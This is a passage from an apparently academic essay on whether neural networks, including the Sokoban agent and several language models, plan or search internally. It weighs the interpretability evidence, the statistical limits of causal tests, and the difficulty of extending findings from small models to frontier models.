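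*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) gives a better idea of how often models plan. It sets out causal criteria for planning and applies them to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on a standard set of short programming problems. The model planned in some places and improvised in others, sometimes switching between one token and the next. Gemma also improvised on a poem task where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned. A researcher could therefore make Gemma look like a planner or an improviser by choosing which examples to report.

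Selective reporting is a related problem. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, that researchers often present selected examples and may omit failures and coverage figures. Suppose 20 teams each examine a network without search, each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking it for a planner, and only the mistaken teams publish. The chance of at least one published planner is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Even if the optimizer view made such a publication certain, the likelihood ratio against the strong form would be only about 1.6.

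This worry is smaller for the Sokoban agent than for most of the language models. Two teams found plans in the same type of network, and Taufeeque and colleagues found similar parts in four more networks they trained from different starting weights. By contrast, the evidence for a rhyme plan at the newline in Gemma-3-27B comes from 100 completions, and its best figure comes from whichever layer showed the largest effect.

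The choice of tasks can also favour the dissolution argument, because the reported bags of heuristics come mostly from tasks, such as arithmetic, that do not reward comparing the outcomes of actions.

### Different mechanisms behind the same behaviour

A system can give the right answer for an unexpected reason. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model may be as accurate on typical photographs as one that recognizes the fish itself. A researcher can tell the two apart only by changing the input so that their answers would differ, or by examining their internals.

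He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out when a finite number of experiments can settle a claim about a mechanism. They consider claims of the form "this measure of the mechanism is above c", and a testing rule that may assert a false claim with probability at most α. The mechanisms for which the claim is false are its *falsifying mechanisms*. What matters is how hard it is to distinguish the real mechanism θ from the falsifying mechanism θ′ that most resembles it in the experiment:

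D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))

Here a is a kind of intervention, wₐ is the share of trials that use it, and Pₐ gives the probabilities of its possible results. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly an average trial favours the real mechanism over the false one. Taking the maximum assumes that the experimenter divides the trials in the best possible way.

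If D* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. If it is positive, a rule that is certain to assert the true claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. Suppose the claim is that an intervention succeeds more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 94%. With α = 5%, D* is about 0.0102 and the minimum is about 293 trials. If the true rate is 91%, the minimum is about 5,230. Reducing the gap from four percentage points to one therefore makes the minimum about 18 times as large.

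He and colleagues built a pair of small networks for which D* is zero if the experimenter sees only inputs and outputs. One has internal loops and the other is a simple chain, but at a fixed delay after each input, their outputs have exactly the same probabilities. An experimenter who also records one internal unit can reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

Trained networks also differ in this way. He and colleagues trained 30 small networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones, and all 30 were perfectly accurate. They then looked for the smallest set of units that carried the answer. A set counted as carrying the answer if replacing its activations with those from another input switched the answer more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

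They ran similar tests on attention heads in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each test, they recorded the claim and predicted how many interventions it would take. They established 220 of 223 claims, and for 89% of these the number of interventions fell within the predicted range. They also tested the common practice of trying every candidate set on the same prompts and accepting the claim if any set scores above the threshold. With 100 prompts, this practice accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point.

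Showing that some set of at most k heads is enough requires only one example, and took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. Showing that no pair of heads was enough required ruling out every pair, and took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. The claim that a network searches resembles the first, and the claim that it never searches resembles the second, so the strong form is much harder to establish than to refute, even for one network.

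These results assume that the experimenter can intervene inside the network and can say exactly which mechanisms would make the claim false. The tests on language models draw each prompt independently from a fixed set of templates, so the guarantee covers only prompts of that type. Practical tests approach the minimum testing effort only when α is very small. The most important restriction here is that the claims are about *which* heads carry an answer, and such a claim can be true whether the model searched for the answer or looked it up. To apply the method to planning, someone would first have to define search as a measurable quantity, and nobody has done this. A claim that a network never searches would also need a list of every form that search could take.

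A network's computation may not have a single correct description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small networks and found many sets of components that perfectly reproduced a network's behaviour. Each set had several valid interpretations, some of which described different algorithms, and strict causal tests did not distinguish between them. The same network could conceivably be explained both as a search and as a collection of heuristics.

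Researchers do sometimes resolve larger disagreements of this kind. Barez and colleagues describe networks trained on group operations, which combine elements of a mathematical structure much as two successive shuffles of a deck combine into one. One team explained how the networks did this, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third found a broader account that included both. Each explanation fitted the evidence its proponents had at the time. A convincing account of how the Sokoban agent plans could similarly turn out to be part of a broader one.

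### When either side can redescribe a result

More data will not help decide between the views if the two sides use words differently. Each kernel in the Sokoban agent combines numbers from a square and its neighbours according to a fixed rule. A defender of the dissolution argument can accurately call every kernel a heuristic, and a defender of the optimizer reply can just as accurately call the whole process a search.

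The definition of search has already affected published conclusions. Taufeeque and colleagues first concluded that the Sokoban agent does not search, and later called the same type of agent a mesa-optimizer. They had better evidence the second time, but they had also used a stricter definition of search the first time.

If defenders of a view would accept any result as a confirmation, the result cannot count for the view. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, hold that an explanation in mechanistic interpretability should be falsifiable. For this dispute, researchers would have to agree on what counts as search before they run the experiment. One possible criterion for a Sokoban agent is that, on unfamiliar levels:

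- the agent represents at least two routes for a box before it commits to one, and
- changing only where one route leads, while leaving the squares near the box alone, reverses its choice in at least 80% of cases.

The second condition distinguishes a response to consequences from a response to nearby features. The 80% figure is arbitrary, but setting it in advance is better than choosing a more reasonable one after seeing the results. Researchers should also check that a standard search program passes the test and that a program that uses only local rules about the current board fails it.

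The verdict still depends on the criterion. The Sokoban agent would probably satisfy this one when a wall blocks one of the routes, because it erases blocked routes. It would fail a criterion that also required it to prefer whichever route earned more reward, since it chose the longer of two routes in the test where both were equally close to complete. Someone who chose between the two criteria after seeing these results could therefore get either verdict.

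A sharp threshold can exaggerate small differences. He and colleagues followed a language model through the second half of its training and counted the heads that carried its answer, using a threshold of 95%. The count went from two to three and back to two, while the model's accuracy hardly changed. A network near the threshold for "search" could gain and lose the label in the same way. Studies would be more informative if they reported how many candidates a network compares, how many steps ahead it predicts and how far this carries over to new tasks, and if researchers agreed in advance on what each view predicts for those numbers.

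### From small networks to frontier models

Leela, the Sokoban agent and many of the language models in the rhyme studies are small by current standards. Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, are much larger and train on far more varied tasks. Finding a planner in a small network shows that training can produce one, but it does not settle whether frontier models plan in the same way.

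The evidence that circuits found in one model carry over to others is mixed. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for modular arithmetic in three families of language models and found them 52–82% similar in structure. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) used circuits from smaller models to predict circuits in larger ones. This worked best between Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and less well across larger size gaps, which were still smaller than the gap between a small open model and a frontier model.

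Mechanisms can also change abruptly with model size. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found that the circuits for recalling facts in Qwen2.5 models collapse into a single bottleneck above a certain size. He and colleagues found no steady trend with size in the same family. Recalling a country's capital depended on three attention heads in the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, but on two in the model with 1.5 billion. So a trend across a few small models is a poor guide to a much larger model.

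*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) shows how hard this makes it to interpret a negative result. It repeated the test for rhyme planning on smaller open models, using 8,640 composed lines. Interventions at the newline almost completely determined the next word, but their effect faded before the end of the line and did not change the rhyme. Each intervention worked best at one position, as in Haiku, but adding any vector had the most effect there. Finding such a position is therefore weak evidence of a plan.

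The paper offers three explanations. The models may be too small to plan, since the paper assumes Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger. They may plan in a way the method cannot detect, or they may improvise. Either of the first two explanations is compatible with the optimizer view, and the third is compatible with the dissolution argument, so the result does little to discriminate between the two views. A test on a much larger open model would be more useful, especially if proponents of both views stated their predictions beforehand.

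Current methods apply only partly to frontier models. According to Barez and colleagues, training the readable stand-in networks used to trace features can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters, and they consider such training impractical for frontier models. The circuits researchers find typically account for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. Most methods also explain the choice of a single token, whereas a plan for a long task would extend over thousands. Many recent models send each token through only some of their components, called experts. In these models, patching an activation can change which experts later layers use, making it hard to tell what the patch itself did.

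A model's size may not be the main obstacle to studying it. Venkatesh found that grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share part of their computation, produced more concentrated and stable circuits than the standard design in models of similar size. Some large models may therefore be easier to study than smaller ones. However, Venkatesh examined simple tasks, such as recalling facts and completing repeated patterns, and a circuit for planning may be more spread out.

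Incomplete coverage weakens negative findings most. Suppose researchers examine 30% of a frontier model's computation, would recognize any search there, and find none. If the model does search, and the search is equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, they had a 70% chance of missing it. Finding nothing is therefore only about 1.4 times (1/0.7) as likely if the model does not search as if it does. The ratio is lower still if they might not recognize an unfamiliar form of search. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly which parts they examined and claim only that they found no such mechanism there.

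One well-tested mechanism is enough to show that a model can search, even if researchers have not examined the rest of the model. But looking for such a mechanism requires access to the model's activations, which companies often do not provide for their most capable models. For those models, outside researchers depend largely on what the developers choose to test and publish, as with Anthropic's experiments on how its models represent graders.
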